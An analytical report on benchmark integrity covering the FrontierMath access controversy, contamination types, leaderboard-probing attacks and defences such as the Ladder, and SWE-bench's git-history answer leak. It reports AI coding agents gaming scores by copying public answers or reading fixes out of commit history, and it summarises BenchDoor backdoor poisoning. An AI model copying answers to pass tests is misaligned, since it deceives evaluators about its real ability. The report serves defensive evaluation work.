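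A symptom checker that receives a case and returns a diagnosis code has little opportunity for this, so the host's diagram can stay as it is. An agent that runs commands in the host's own sandbox needs its own rectangle, outside a trust boundary, even though it runs on the host's hardware. The team should then go through the table again with the agent as the attacker and ask whether it could read the test store, change the scorer or reach a machine that is not in the diagram.

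## Test questions that leak before the run: the FrontierMath case

In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. Mathematicians wrote the problems, and a typical one takes a researcher in the right field several hours. Each has an exact answer, often a very large number, so a program can check it and a model is very unlikely to guess it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the problems as "unpublished".

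According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the problem writers signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch told them not to email about the problems or put them into Overleaf or Colab, online services for writing papers and running code. These rules protected the test against theft and careless leaks, but a contract gave most of it to OpenAI, one of the companies whose models Epoch was going to test.

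### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. The public learned of this support on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. The best models had scored about 2% when the benchmark came out. Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not mention that OpenAI had access to the problems.

Epoch AI gave the details of its arrangement with OpenAI in January 2025, after complaints from writers and researchers. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions for 250 and would receive only the statements for the other 50. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It had also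 needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, which it requested before the November announcement and received shortly before OpenAI presented o3.

Many of the writers had not known about this. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch apologised in the LessWrong discussion and added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Someone told Epoch to get that in writing. One of the writers replied that even a written promise would not be very reassuring, because it was unclear how anyone could check it and people often train on data without noticing.

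The 50 held-out problems were not ready when OpenAI announced its 25% score. Besiroglu described them as an existing safeguard, but Epoch's lead mathematician said at about the same time that Epoch was still developing the set and had not verified the score. The mathematician personally thought the score was legitimate.

### Why Epoch measured 10%

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. Epoch tested it and published its result on 18 April (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). The model scored about 10%.

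There are more ordinary explanations than cheating for the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's scores for o3. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI's December results had included a lower score that matched Epoch's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, given the model more computing time, or tested it on different problems, since an earlier version of the benchmark had 180 problems and Epoch used 290. *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) reports that OpenAI said the released o3 was "tuned for speed".

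The choice of problems probably accounts for only part of the gap. A score of 10% on 290 problems is 29 correct answers. Even if all 29 were among the earlier 180, o3 would have scored only 16% on those. Most of the rest of the gap presumably came from extra computing, a better harness or a different version of the model. OpenAI also announced two very different scores for a smaller model, o3-mini, and Epoch's own test gave 11%, close to the lower one. Someone from Epoch's side commented on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that the public almost certainly had no way to get the higher performance out of o3-mini. Anyone who chose the released o3 because of the 25% would probably have been misled too, whether or not any problems had leaked into its training.

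### Access is not the same as training

It is certain that OpenAI had the problems and most of the solutions. Nobody has shown that it trained a model on them.

The public version of o3 scored 10% on Epoch's test, which is some evidence that it had not memorised the solutions. OpenAI had the solutions to at least 240 of the 290 problems in that test, and if the model had memorised half of them, it would have scored over 40%. The result is weaker evidence about the version OpenAI tested in December.

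A company can also benefit from the answers without training on them. Several people in the LessWrong discussion worried that OpenAI could score one experimental model after another on the problems and keep the changes that raised the score. This would not break OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems, but the finished model would still be partly fitted to the test. ITU's limit on submissions would not prevent this, because the company can score the models itself.

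Epoch could later check for signs of this using Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems it added in 2025. Two are public, OpenAI has 28 with their solutions, and Epoch held out the other 20. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI had (18%) and 10 of the 20 held-out problems (50%). Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* calls this "no evidence of over-fitting".

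That is correct, since cheating should have produced the opposite pattern. But if the two groups were equally hard, a gap this large in favour of the held-out group would occur by chance only about one time in fifty. The held-out problems were therefore probably easier, at least for this model, which could have hidden a modest unfair advantage on the other 28. A better check would be to split a rival model's results in the same way. There would be reason to worry if OpenAI's model did better relative to the rival on the 28 problems OpenAI had than on the held-out ones.

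### Faulty problems and present scores

When Epoch launched FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. By October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025). In May 2026 it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. On 12 June it published a new version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch had corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, which left 338. These changes affected 42% of the original set. Scores went up but the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same, according to posts quoted in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

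The errors may have survived for so long partly because the problems were secret and few people could check them. But the wrong answers in the old key could help detect leaks. If a model gives the same wrong number as the key, and no natural mistake leads to that number, the model probably had access to the key. A host that corrects its test should therefore keep the old answers and compare them with the models' replies.

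*Calabi-Yau at 50* (Y.-H. He, 2026), an account by one of the people who wrote the problems, puts Tier 4 scores close to zero in April 2025 and at about 10% that October. In September 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores on the corrected version of 97.6% for the company's new model and 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, or 40 and 36 of the 41 remaining private problems. Anthropic's result shows that a model can come close to the top without the exclusive access that OpenAI still has to part of the benchmark. Tier 4 can no longer be used to look for an unfair advantage in the best models, because a model that misses one problem in 41 does well on both the held-out problems and the others.

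### How test items get out

Test questions can leak through a funder whose contract entitles it to receive them. The host's security measures will not detect this because nobody is breaking in. At Epoch, the export alert from the symptom-checker threat model would only have recorded an authorised delivery to the funder.

The people who write the problems also know them. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to FrontierMath, and job advertisements offered between $300 and $1,000 per problem, according to a comment in the LessWrong discussion. Each writer knows only a few problems, so an attacker would have to bribe dozens of them to get most of the test, but only one employee of the host with access to the whole collection. Writers may also go to work for AI companies. The number theorist Ken Ono, who wrote problems for Tier 4, left academia in December 2025 for Axiom, an AI start-up, and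 many mathematicians have since made similar moves, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50*. There is no sign that any of them passed on a problem, but once a writer works for a developer, the host has little protection beyond the non-disclosure agreement.

Test questions can also leak by accident. Overleaf and Colab store what people type on other companies' servers, which is presumably why Epoch banned them. A host's own website can leak questions too, as the symptom group's did.

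Sometimes the answer to a test question was public before the question existed. For example, a doctor may base a test case on a published case report, and that report may be in the model's training data. The model can then recall the diagnosis even though nothing has leaked from the host.

Every test run over a connection to a model sends the questions to whoever operates the model. When Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch's software kept timing out, so it ran the test by hand on the ChatGPT website. This sent all 48 private Tier 4 problems to OpenAI's servers, including the 20 that Epoch had held out. OpenAI did not receive Epoch's solutions to those 20, but its model solved half of them in that test.

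Epoch has been more careful with some other developers. For data security, it ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on the servers of another firm, Fireworks. The connection failed so often that Epoch tested only 100 randomly chosen problems from the easier tiers, which made the score less precise. When Epoch tested Google's AI co-mathematician, a system of several cooperating agents, it typed in the problems and collected the answers itself. The developers saw neither the problems nor the system's workspace during the test, according to *AI co-mathematician* (2026). Epoch still had to trust Google with whatever its servers stored. Technical methods can hide prompts from the developer, but Epoch used none in these tests.

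### What the controls miss

The simplest control is an access list, which names everyone who may open the test. It is most useful with a log of who did. If Epoch had shown its mathematicians such a list, they would have learned that OpenAI had access. An access list cannot control what people do with the questions they are allowed to see.

A second held-out set can reveal that the first has leaked, because a model that has seen the first set should do better on it than on the second. As Tier 4 showed, this works only if the two sets are equally difficult, so the host should assign problems to them at random. The sets also have to be large, because with 20 problems, one extra correct answer moves the score by five percentage points. Giving a developer the problem statements without the solutions, as in Epoch's agreement with OpenAI, protects the test less than it used to, because a company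 whose model solves nearly all such problems can produce most of the solutions itself.

A canary string is a long random sequence of characters that the host puts into every file containing test items. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any file that contains it. If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, it has almost certainly been trained on such a file. Canary strings help prevent accidental training on test items if developers run the search, but they do nothing against someone who copies a problem without the string. Searching for the wording of the items misses any that have been reworded. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on reworded items raised a fairly small model to the level of GPT-4.

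Encryption protects a stolen file as long as the thief lacks the key. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) propose PeerBench, a platform that can draw its test items from an encrypted reserve and keeps them secret until the run. The people who check the tests would also publish hashes of the items and answers in advance, so that others could detect later changes. But a hash cannot show who has read an item, and the host must decrypt the test for anyone with a right to see it. Wohnig and colleagues warn that benchmark makers may collude with model makers.

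PeerBench would also replace a fixed share of its items every round. Fresh items are probably the strongest control on this list. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old flaws had affected such results, so it built a version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra's score fell to 39%, and that of the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Some of the drop may be due to leaked knowledge, but the new flaws may also be harder to exploit, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

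Epoch AI has tried a test with no answers to steal. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems that were still unsolved in August 2026, and models have to prove or disprove each one. The advantage did not last long, because in October OpenAI released more than 700 proofs, which solved many of the problems at once. Epoch AI warns that published solutions may end up in the training data of later models. Writing new problems with known answers is slow, and FrontierMath's 42% error rate suggests that a host who rushed would get many of them wrong.

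### Five kinds of contamination

Most of these controls try to keep the test items away from the developer. Angulo and colleagues argue that this solves only one of five problems. They define contamination as answer-related information that reaches a model by a route other than the ability the test is meant to measure, and they classify it by which safeguards it gets past.

| Type | What gives the model an advantage | Example | Main remedy |
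|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item itself, even translated or partly reworded | A public test is in the training data | Hold the items out |
| Derivative | The material behind the item | A private genetics test uses published case reports | Control the sources, or combine several in one item |
| Temporal | The outcome of the event in question | A model "predicts" a gene discovery made before its training ended | Ask about things still unresolved when training ended |
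| Distributional | Practice on very similar items | A model solves new word problems but fails when the names or numbers change | Change such details and compare the scores |
| Acquired | Answers the model gets during the test | An agent finds the test on the web | Isolate the run and review its record |

Contamination is direct if holding the test out would have prevented the exposure, and derivative if it would not have. For example, contamination is direct if a translated copy of a FrontierMath problem got into a training set. It is derivative if a mathematician based the problem on a published paper and the model was trained on that paper.

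The main claim, that holding a test out prevents only the first type of contamination, is therefore true almost by definition. It is still a useful warning to a host that thinks locking up its test is enough. A test can also be held out from one developer but available to another, as FrontierMath was, so even direct contamination has to be judged separately for each company's models.

Whether the other types are a problem depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Training on thousands of case reports may make a symptom checker a better product, and a buyer would not mind. But the same training would spoil a test meant to measure how well the product reasons about diseases it has never encountered. Angulo and colleagues therefore count prior knowledge as contamination only when it replaces the ability the test is meant to measure. They have not yet checked their five types against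 a broad collection of known cases.

Angulo and colleagues want every published score to come with a short form. It covers how the model did on different parts of the test, how much computing and how many attempts it had, which of the five types of contamination the tester controlled, and whether others can generate new items. Testers may answer "unknown". OpenAI could hardly have marked direct contamination as controlled for o3 without explaining what it had done with the solutions it held. But nobody outside could have checked the explanation, because the form relies on the tester's honesty. Angulo and colleagues also recommend publishing the procedure for generating items, so that others can make new ones. A developer could use it to make unlimited practice material, which might worsen distributional contamination.

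To see how much testers already disclose, two outsiders read system cards (developers' reports on their models), benchmark papers and evaluation reports. They noted how fully each document described the conditions behind its first capability score. Of the 38 documents in the final count, 5%, or about two, fully reported controls on direct contamination, and another 16% mentioned the subject without enough detail. None fully reported controls on derivative contamination, and none addressed all five types.

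The two readers often disagreed. Their agreement scores on the eight questions ranged from 0.00, no better than chance, to 0.35, with a median of 0.21. The lowest scores are partly an effect of the measure, which drops sharply when nearly every answer is "absent". On derivative contamination, for example, the readers gave the same answer for 79% of the documents and still scored 0.00. Disagreement about acquired contamination was more serious, because the readers often could not agree whether the question applied to a document. One of the taxonomy's authors settled the disputed answers, about a third of the total. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable. It is safer to conclude that most documents disclose very little, since even partial mentions of direct contamination were rare.

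### Benchmarks as bait

So far this report has treated the developer as the suspect and the host as the victim, but developers can also be victims. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) describes an attack called BenchDoor, in which someone poisons a small part of a benchmark, or of a training set that promises better results on an existing benchmark, and publishes it. A developer who trains a model on this data gets a higher score, but the model also gains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input has a certain feature. One backdoor in the paper made a model label posts about AI as negative, regardless of their content.

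Wu and colleagues tried five versions of the attack, which differ in what the attacker controls and how the developer uses the data. They ran each version on three tasks with two families of models, and the attacker poisoned between 2% and 10% of the data. The benchmark score rose in all 30 combinations, and the backdoor worked on 82% to 100% of new inputs with the feature that triggers it. In some versions, the developer had another model write new examples based on the test items and then deleted any that were too similar to the originals. The backdoor still worked at least 90% of the time in those versions.

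The models in these experiments were small, with three or four billion parameters, and the developer trained them further on the attacker's data only. A large company would probably mix such data with much other material, and the experiments do not show how well a backdoor would survive that. They do show that training on leaked test items is a risk for the developer as well, because a company that buys stolen test questions does not know what else is in the file.

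Keeping a test secret stops an attacker from using its items in this way, because developers cannot train on items they never see. The attack still works if the attacker supplies a separate training set. The developer trains on that data, submits the new model to an honest host, and keeps the model because it scored higher.

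## Working out hidden answers from returned scores: leaderboard probing

Each score a host returns depends on the test's hidden answers, so scores can reveal those answers even if the host keeps the test from every funder, writer and employee. Working out answers this way, called leaderboard probing, requires only an account and permission to submit more than once.

### One changed answer, or 400 random sheets

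Suppose a test has 1,000 microscope images, and the entrant must say whether each one shows malaria parasites. The host returns the exact percentage of correct answers. If an entrant scores 50.0%, changes only the answer for the first image and then scores 50.1%, the new answer is right. If the score drops to 49.9%, the old answer was right. The entrant can work out the whole answer key in 1,000 submissions by repeating this for the other images.

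*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that makes faster progress at the start. The attacker submits hundreds of randomly filled answer sheets, keeps those that score at least half, and answers each question the way most of the kept sheets do. A slightly stronger version also uses the sheets that score below half, by reversing every answer on them. For example, a sheet with 480 right answers out of 1,000 becomes one with 520.

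A random sheet gets 500 answers right on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 16. Once the attacker has reversed the sheets below 500, the average is about 512.6. Each sheet now agrees with the correct answer to any given question with probability 0.5126, or 1/2 + 0.399/√n for a test with n questions. That is a tiny advantage, but it adds up when many sheets vote. Out of 400 sheets, about 205 vote for the correct answer on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the majority is right whenever more than 200 do. This happens about 69% of the time. For k sheets the formula is

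accuracy of the majority ≈ Φ(0.798 × √(k/n))

where Φ is the normal distribution function. The attacker scores 69% on the test without having looked at an image, and would still score 50% on new ones. Blum and Hardt's original version, which throws the bad sheets away, gets to about 64%.

| Submissions | Expected score, changing one answer at a time | Expected score, random sheets and a majority vote |
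|---|---|---|
| 25 | 51% | 55% |
| 100 | 55% | 60% |
| 400 | 70% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 79% |

The simple method does as well as random answer sheets at 400 submissions, but it works poorly when scores are rounded. If the host rounds to whole percentages, changing one answer usually makes no visible difference. The scores of random sheets typically differ by a percentage point or two, so rounding hides much less.

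Hiding the images doesn't stop the attack either. In ITU's closed design, the uploaded program can still compute a random-looking yes or no from each image file, using a different rule in every submission. The last submission can then answer with the majority vote of 400 such rules. A host that reads its logs should notice hundreds of submissions scoring around 50%, but it would have more trouble spotting an attacker who starts from a decent model and randomises only some of its answers.

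### Metrics that give away several answers at once

Many contests score entrants' predicted probabilities with log-loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, averaged over all items. A lower score is better, and a confident wrong answer raises it sharply. The entrant can choose the probabilities so that every possible combination of correct answers produces a different score.

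Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, gives an example with two items and three classes, A, B and C. The entrant gives the first item probabilities of 13.5%, 36.8% and 49.7%, and the second 0.03%, 1.8% and 98.1%. These are the nine scores the host could return:

| | Second item is A | Second item is B | Second item is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item is A | 5.00 | 3.00 | 1.01 |
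| First item is B | 4.50 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| First item is C | 4.35 | 2.35 | 0.36 |

If the score is 3.00, the first item is A and the second is B, so one submission has revealed both answers.

Whitehill tried this in 2017 on a live contest with $100,000 in prize money on Kaggle, the most widely used platform for machine-learning competitions. The task was to sort cervical scans into three categories to help choose a treatment. In the first stage, Kaggle allowed five submissions a day and returned the log-loss on all 512 test images. Whitehill worked out the labels of up to six images per submission and had all 512 after fewer than 100 submissions. The entry got a perfect score and placed fourth out of 848, although Whitehill had never downloaded the images. Six images per submission was the practical limit because a seventh would have raised the number of possible label combinations from 729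 to 2,187, and Whitehill could not find probabilities that kept so many scores far enough apart.

For the second stage Kaggle added more images, but the ranking that contestants could see still used the original 512 until the end, so Whitehill's entry kept its perfect score for about two weeks. In the final ranking, which used all the images, it fell to 225th. It still beat more than 600 other contestants, although it contained the correct answers for only a quarter of the images and gave equal probabilities for the rest. Whitehill concluded that hosts should rank contestants only on items that have never contributed to a returned score.

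### Limits, rounding and split tests

The most common control is a limit on submissions, usually set per day or per week. But under the formula for random sheets, an attacker's gain depends on the total number of submissions divided by the number of questions. To keep that gain to five points on a yes/no test with 1,000 questions, the host could allow only about 25 submissions in total. An attacker limited to five a day could make that many in five days.

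Rounding works well against the log-loss attack. Whitehill simulated a test of 2,048 items, of which an unknown 512 counted towards the score. When the host returned five decimals, the attacker got 94% of the labels right. This fell to 59% with three decimals and 39% with one, not much better than the 33% expected from guessing. Accuracy scores are harder to protect by rounding. Blum and Hardt showed that submitting random answer sheets still works if the rounding error is no larger than 1/√n, which is about three percentage points for 1,000 questions. At the time, Kaggle rounded to five decimals, which is much too fine to stop this attack on any realistic test. Rounding coarsely enough to stop it would also hide most of the differences that honest entrants care about.

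Kaggle's main protection is to split the test into a public part and a private part. Contestants submit answers for all the items without knowing which part each item belongs to. They see only their public score during the contest, and the private score decides who wins. An attacker who had reached 69% on the public part with random sheets would get 50% on the private part.

The split works only if the private scores stay private. According to Security Report's *Kaggle fixes vulnerability that disclosed private leaderboard data via API*, contestants found that Kaggle's web interface was sending out private results before contests had ended. Kaggle fixed the fault and denied that there had been a data breach. The split also works only once. Kaggle releases the private scores when a contest ends, and anyone who had submitted 400 random sheets could then use those scores to attack the private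 part. The contest is over by then, but a permanent platform like ITU's would need a new private part for every round.

### Publishing only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt proposed the Ladder, a mechanism in which the host returns a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the host repeats the old best. With a margin of one point and a previous best of 80%, a submission that gets 80.6% right and one that gets 45% right both receive the reply "80%". The host also rounds each new score to a multiple of the margin.

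The random-sheet attack depends on seeing which sheets scored slightly better than half, and the Ladder hides nearly all of this information. With a margin of one point, a team can record at most about 100 improvements, however often it submits. This limits how many different series of replies the host could send, and so how much a team can learn from them.

Blum and Hardt used this to bound the error, which is the gap between the published best score and the true quality of the team's best submission. With n test items, k submissions and a suitable margin, the Ladder's error is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). If the host returns every score, the attack can push the error up to the order of √(k/n). On a 1,000-question test, going from 400 to 40,000 submissions makes √(k/n) ten times as large but raises the Ladder's bound by only about a tenth. No mechanism can get the error below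 the order of √(log(k)/n), because the best of many submissions has usually been lucky, just as the best of 400 random answer sheets scores about 55%.

The guarantee is close to useless for small tests. With 1,000 questions and 400 submissions, the exact form of the bound allows an error of about 35 percentage points, even with the best choice of margin. The host would need more than 300,000 questions to guarantee an error below five points. But the bound covers the worst case, and the Ladder did much better when Blum and Hardt simulated a random-sheet attack on 4,000 labels. The error in the published score was no larger than the luck of the best sheet would explain.

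That simulation used a version of the Ladder without a fixed margin. A new sheet must beat the old one by more than the standard error of the difference between them, so the host does not have to choose a margin. Blum and Hardt call this test a heuristic, and their proof does not cover it. The standard error shrinks when two sheets are nearly identical, so an attacker can exploit the test by changing two answers at a time. If both changes are right, the score rises by two answers while the required gain is only about 1.4, so the host publishes the new score. Starting from a random sheet, this happens for about a quarter of the pairs, and 400 submissions take the attacker from 50% to about 70%, the same as without the Ladder. A fixed margin of one percentage point, or ten answers, would hide these gains.

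The proof also assumes that each competitor has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculated that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a host facing an attacker with 30 accounts needs 30 times as many items. For this case, Blum and Hardt suggested a more cautious version with one Ladder for each place in the ranking instead of one for each team.

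Honest entrants lose some useful feedback, because a company whose program failed on half the images gets the same reply as one that made a small real improvement. The effect on the ranking seems slight. Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the Ladder moved a few of the top ten by a place or two, but these differences were not statistically significant.

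### Baidu's thirty accounts

In 2015, ImageNet's yearly contest was among the best-known measures of progress in AI. Programs had to sort 100,000 photographs into 1,000 categories, and teams could send results to the test server twice a week. On 19 May 2015, ImageNet (2015) announced that one group had got around this limit by creating several accounts, and two weeks later it named the group as a team from the Chinese internet company Baidu. The team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between November 2014 and May 2015, a period in which the limit allowed about 48 submissions. More than 40 of the team's submissions were made in five days in March.

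Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58% that month, compared with 4.8% for Google and 4.94% for Microsoft in February, according to AIwire (2015). The organisers said the extra submissions could have let Baidu pick the luckiest of many similar programs and use test results to choose which methods to develop further.

Luck alone probably does not explain Baidu's lead of 0.22 percentage points over Google. On a test of 100,000 images, the best of 200 equally good programs would beat their average by about 0.18 points if their errors were unrelated. Variants of one system tend to make the same errors, so the real advantage from luck was probably smaller. Nobody can say how much Baidu gained from choosing methods based on their test scores.

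The organisers asked Baidu not to submit anything for 12 months. The team apologised for what it called a mistake, and Baidu dismissed the scientist responsible, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *Baidu fires scientist responsible for breaching rules in high-profile supercomputer AI test*.

A limit per account is easy to get around if anyone can open an account with an email address. On 19 May 2026 a contestant on Zindi, another competition platform, complained in *How to catch a cheater?* (2026) about eight accounts in a contest to predict solar radiation. All eight had been created that day, had made the maximum of ten submissions, and had very similar scores. This is only an allegation, but extra submissions would help an entrant under the contest's metric, root mean square error, which measures how far predictions are from the true values. An entrant who changes one prediction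 by a known amount and compares the two exact scores can calculate the true value. A host whose entrants are companies, as on ITU's platform, could check each company's identity and count its submissions together. It would still have to watch for firms that submit on a competitor's behalf.

### The PetFinder winner

Another Kaggle contest, which ended in 2019, asked for programs that predict how quickly pets on the Malaysian adoption site PetFinder.my find a home. The winning team scored 0.912 out of 1 and received $10,000. Nine months later, Benjamin Minixhofer, who had come sixth, was helping the site put the top programs to use when he found test answers hidden in the winning team's program. Vice's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that the team had probably scraped them from Kaggle or PetFinder.my. The program hid the lookup in layers of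 functions with dull names like "get_dict", and it used only some of the answers so that the score would look realistic. Minixhofer calculated that without them the program would have scored about 0.43 and come about 100th.

Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned the member it considered mainly responsible. The team did not need to probe scores, so a submission limit, rounding or the Ladder would have made no difference. Splitting the test into public and private parts also failed, because the team had answers for the private part. The pets were real animals on a public website, where anyone could see which had found homes.

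Minixhofer wanted Kaggle to require every solution to be public. The rules required an open-source licence but didn't require the code to be published. Publication would help against stored answers, since other contestants have a motive to look for them. It would help less against probing, because a model tuned to the test over hundreds of submissions can look ordinary. A host could also run the winning program on new items before paying the prize, which would expose both kinds of cheating.

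### Little overfitting in 120 contests

In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, however, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) found little sign of inflated public rankings in 120 Kaggle contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. They compared each submission's public score with its private score. Tuning models to the public part of the test data would have raised the public scores while the private ones stayed behind, but in nearly all the contests the two rose together.

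The best submissions, which people had probably tuned the most, showed slightly larger gaps. In a contest to predict car insurance purchases, which drew more than 24,000 submissions, the public scores of the top tenth were about one percentage point too high. Most of the contests with large gaps either had very small tests (one had only 90 public items) or had public and private parts that the organisers had not split at random.

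Others have since taken this as reassuring about benchmarks in general. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, says that its authors were "deeply surprised" by the finding and that overfitting appears not to have been a problem in practice. Blum and Hardt had offered a possible explanation, which is that people who use the score only to check whether their latest version is clearly better than the last are acting as if the Ladder were in place.

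Roelofs and colleagues even questioned whether limiting test reuse makes machine learning more reliable at all. Their data can't settle this, because Kaggle restricted how often people could submit and ranked them on the private part of the test set, so nobody could win by overfitting the public part. Developers do have a reason to overfit when a host publishes the same score they tune against. A single attacker like Whitehill would also barely affect comparisons across thousands of submissions.

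Later work gives some reason for concern about honest tuning too. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found at least some overtuning in about 40% of the automated searches for the best model settings that it examined. It also cites theoretical work showing that reusing a test does less harm when items have many possible classes, which makes a yes/no test especially vulnerable. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) points out that no earlier study had isolated what happens when every model in a comparison is tuned on the test. The suspected overfitting of the private ARC-AGI test is another reason for caution. Sharing scores freely is probably safe for a host with a large test and honest entrants, but it isn't safe for one with a few hundred items and a valuable ranking.

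### AI agents that chase a visible score

AI agents can now do the resubmitting. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 34 machine-learning tasks and repeatedly asked them to raise a public score, for up to 30 rounds. A private score, which the agents never saw, showed whether the models had really improved. The agents cheated in 403 of 1,326 runs, mostly by copying the public answers or training on them. Agents that did better on the private score also tended to cheat more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly). In a small pilot, two models reached 100% on the public part in all ten runs while their private accuracy stayed near 81%.

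The public answers were in a file in the agents' workspace, so the agents didn't have to work anything out from scores. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether agents would discover the random-sheet attack on their own. It does show that when a person asks only for a higher score, an agent may well take a shortcut to get it. Explicitly banning use of the answers reduced cheating from every run to one run in 12 (8.3%). But the trial was small, and a benchmark host can't count on entrants to give their agents that instruction.

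Some newer competitions limit how much feedback agents get. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026), an agent writes a program that plays a game against a pool of opponents. By default, it can request 128 small matches, with detailed replays, and 16 evaluations against the whole pool. Its score is the highest Elo rating (a measure of playing strength, as in chess) of any version it had evaluated. This lets the agent experiment without losing a good version, but it also rewards luck. If 16 versions were equally strong, the best rating would overstate their strength by about 1.8 standard errors on average. The organisers could remove this advantage by testing the winning version in fresh matches and publishing only the new rating.

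### How AgentRedBench limits feedback

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026), from the company StackOne, tests whether AI agents obey malicious instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and other business data. Its rules combine several of these controls. The main set of 215 scenarios is closed. A developer files a request, and the maintainers review it, run the evaluation themselves and send back overall results within days. They never return the scenarios, the attacks or the judge's reasoning. Each team can have three named entries on the leaderboard.

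The maintainers hold back about a fifth of the scenarios more strictly than the rest. Developers can ask whether the attack succeeded, partly succeeded or failed in each of the other scenarios, but not in these. With each major version of the benchmark, the maintainers move the held-back scenarios into the ordinary set and replace them with new ones. Existing versions never change, so each result stays tied to a fixed set of scenarios, and comparing results across versions requires running the evaluation again. The rules are not quite consistent, since one passage says that new versions never remove scenarios and another says that major versions retire some.

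The scores are also noisy because a language model writes new attacks for every run. A developer who changes one detail and sees a slightly better score can't be sure the change caused it. This makes probing harder, much as rounding does.

Some of the feedback is still quite detailed. Developers receive verdicts on individual scenarios, which a probing attack would otherwise have to work out, although these are harder to exploit without the scenario text. Even the overall results are broken down by type of business software, and four of the nine types contain a single product. With 215 scenarios spread over 24 products, the figure for a single-product type is based on about nine scenarios. The limit of three entries applies to the leaderboard, not to the number of evaluations, so the slow manual review has to limit submissions instead.

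Comparing a product's scores on the held-back scenarios and the remaining ones could show whether its developer has tuned it to the latter. But a fifth of 215 scenarios is only 43, so for a product that resists about half the attacks, the two scores would have to differ by about 17 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

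## Answers left inside the test environment: SWE-bench and agent leaderboards

Organizations that host well-known benchmarks have left answers where agents can reach them, much like the answer file in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. Agents have to list folders, read files, run programs and often search the web to do the work being tested. If an old log or settings file on the test machine contains an answer, an agent may find it while working as intended. Angulo and colleagues describe this as acquired contamination.

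### Repairs left in the version history

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether AI can repair software. Each task comes from a bug reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The agent gets the bug report and a copy of the project from before the repair, and has to fix the code. The scorer then runs tests that the agent has not seen. As OpenAI explains, some fail until the bug is fixed, and others check that the change has not broken anything else. The best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 of these tasks, according to Epoch AI.

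The copy of the project included its history in Git, a program that records changes to code and stores each saved version, or commit, with a short description. SWE-bench's builders had copied each project after the repair and then restored the files to their earlier state, but in some environments Git still contained the later commits, including the repair. An agent could list all the commits, pick one whose description matched the bug report, and display the corrected code.

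In 2025, users noticed agents reading a project's later history in this way and reported it on GitHub under the title "Repo state loopholes during agentic evaluation". The maintainers confirmed the fault and patched their code for removing that history, which had missed some of it.

Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* lists other benchmarks with the same fault: Multi-SWE-bench, SWE-PolyBench and, to a lesser extent, SWE-bench Multilingual. The builders of SWE-bench Multilingual had removed other lines of development but left tags, which are named pointers to particular versions and can also lead to the repair. SWE-PolyBench's published environments were clean, but anyone who built their own with the benchmark's build code would have reintroduced the leak.

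The leak also affected SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.6 had to write a module for managing users on network equipment. The model searched the commit history, found the commit that had added this module, read the finished code and submitted a copy that differed only in details such as quotation marks and the wording of comments.

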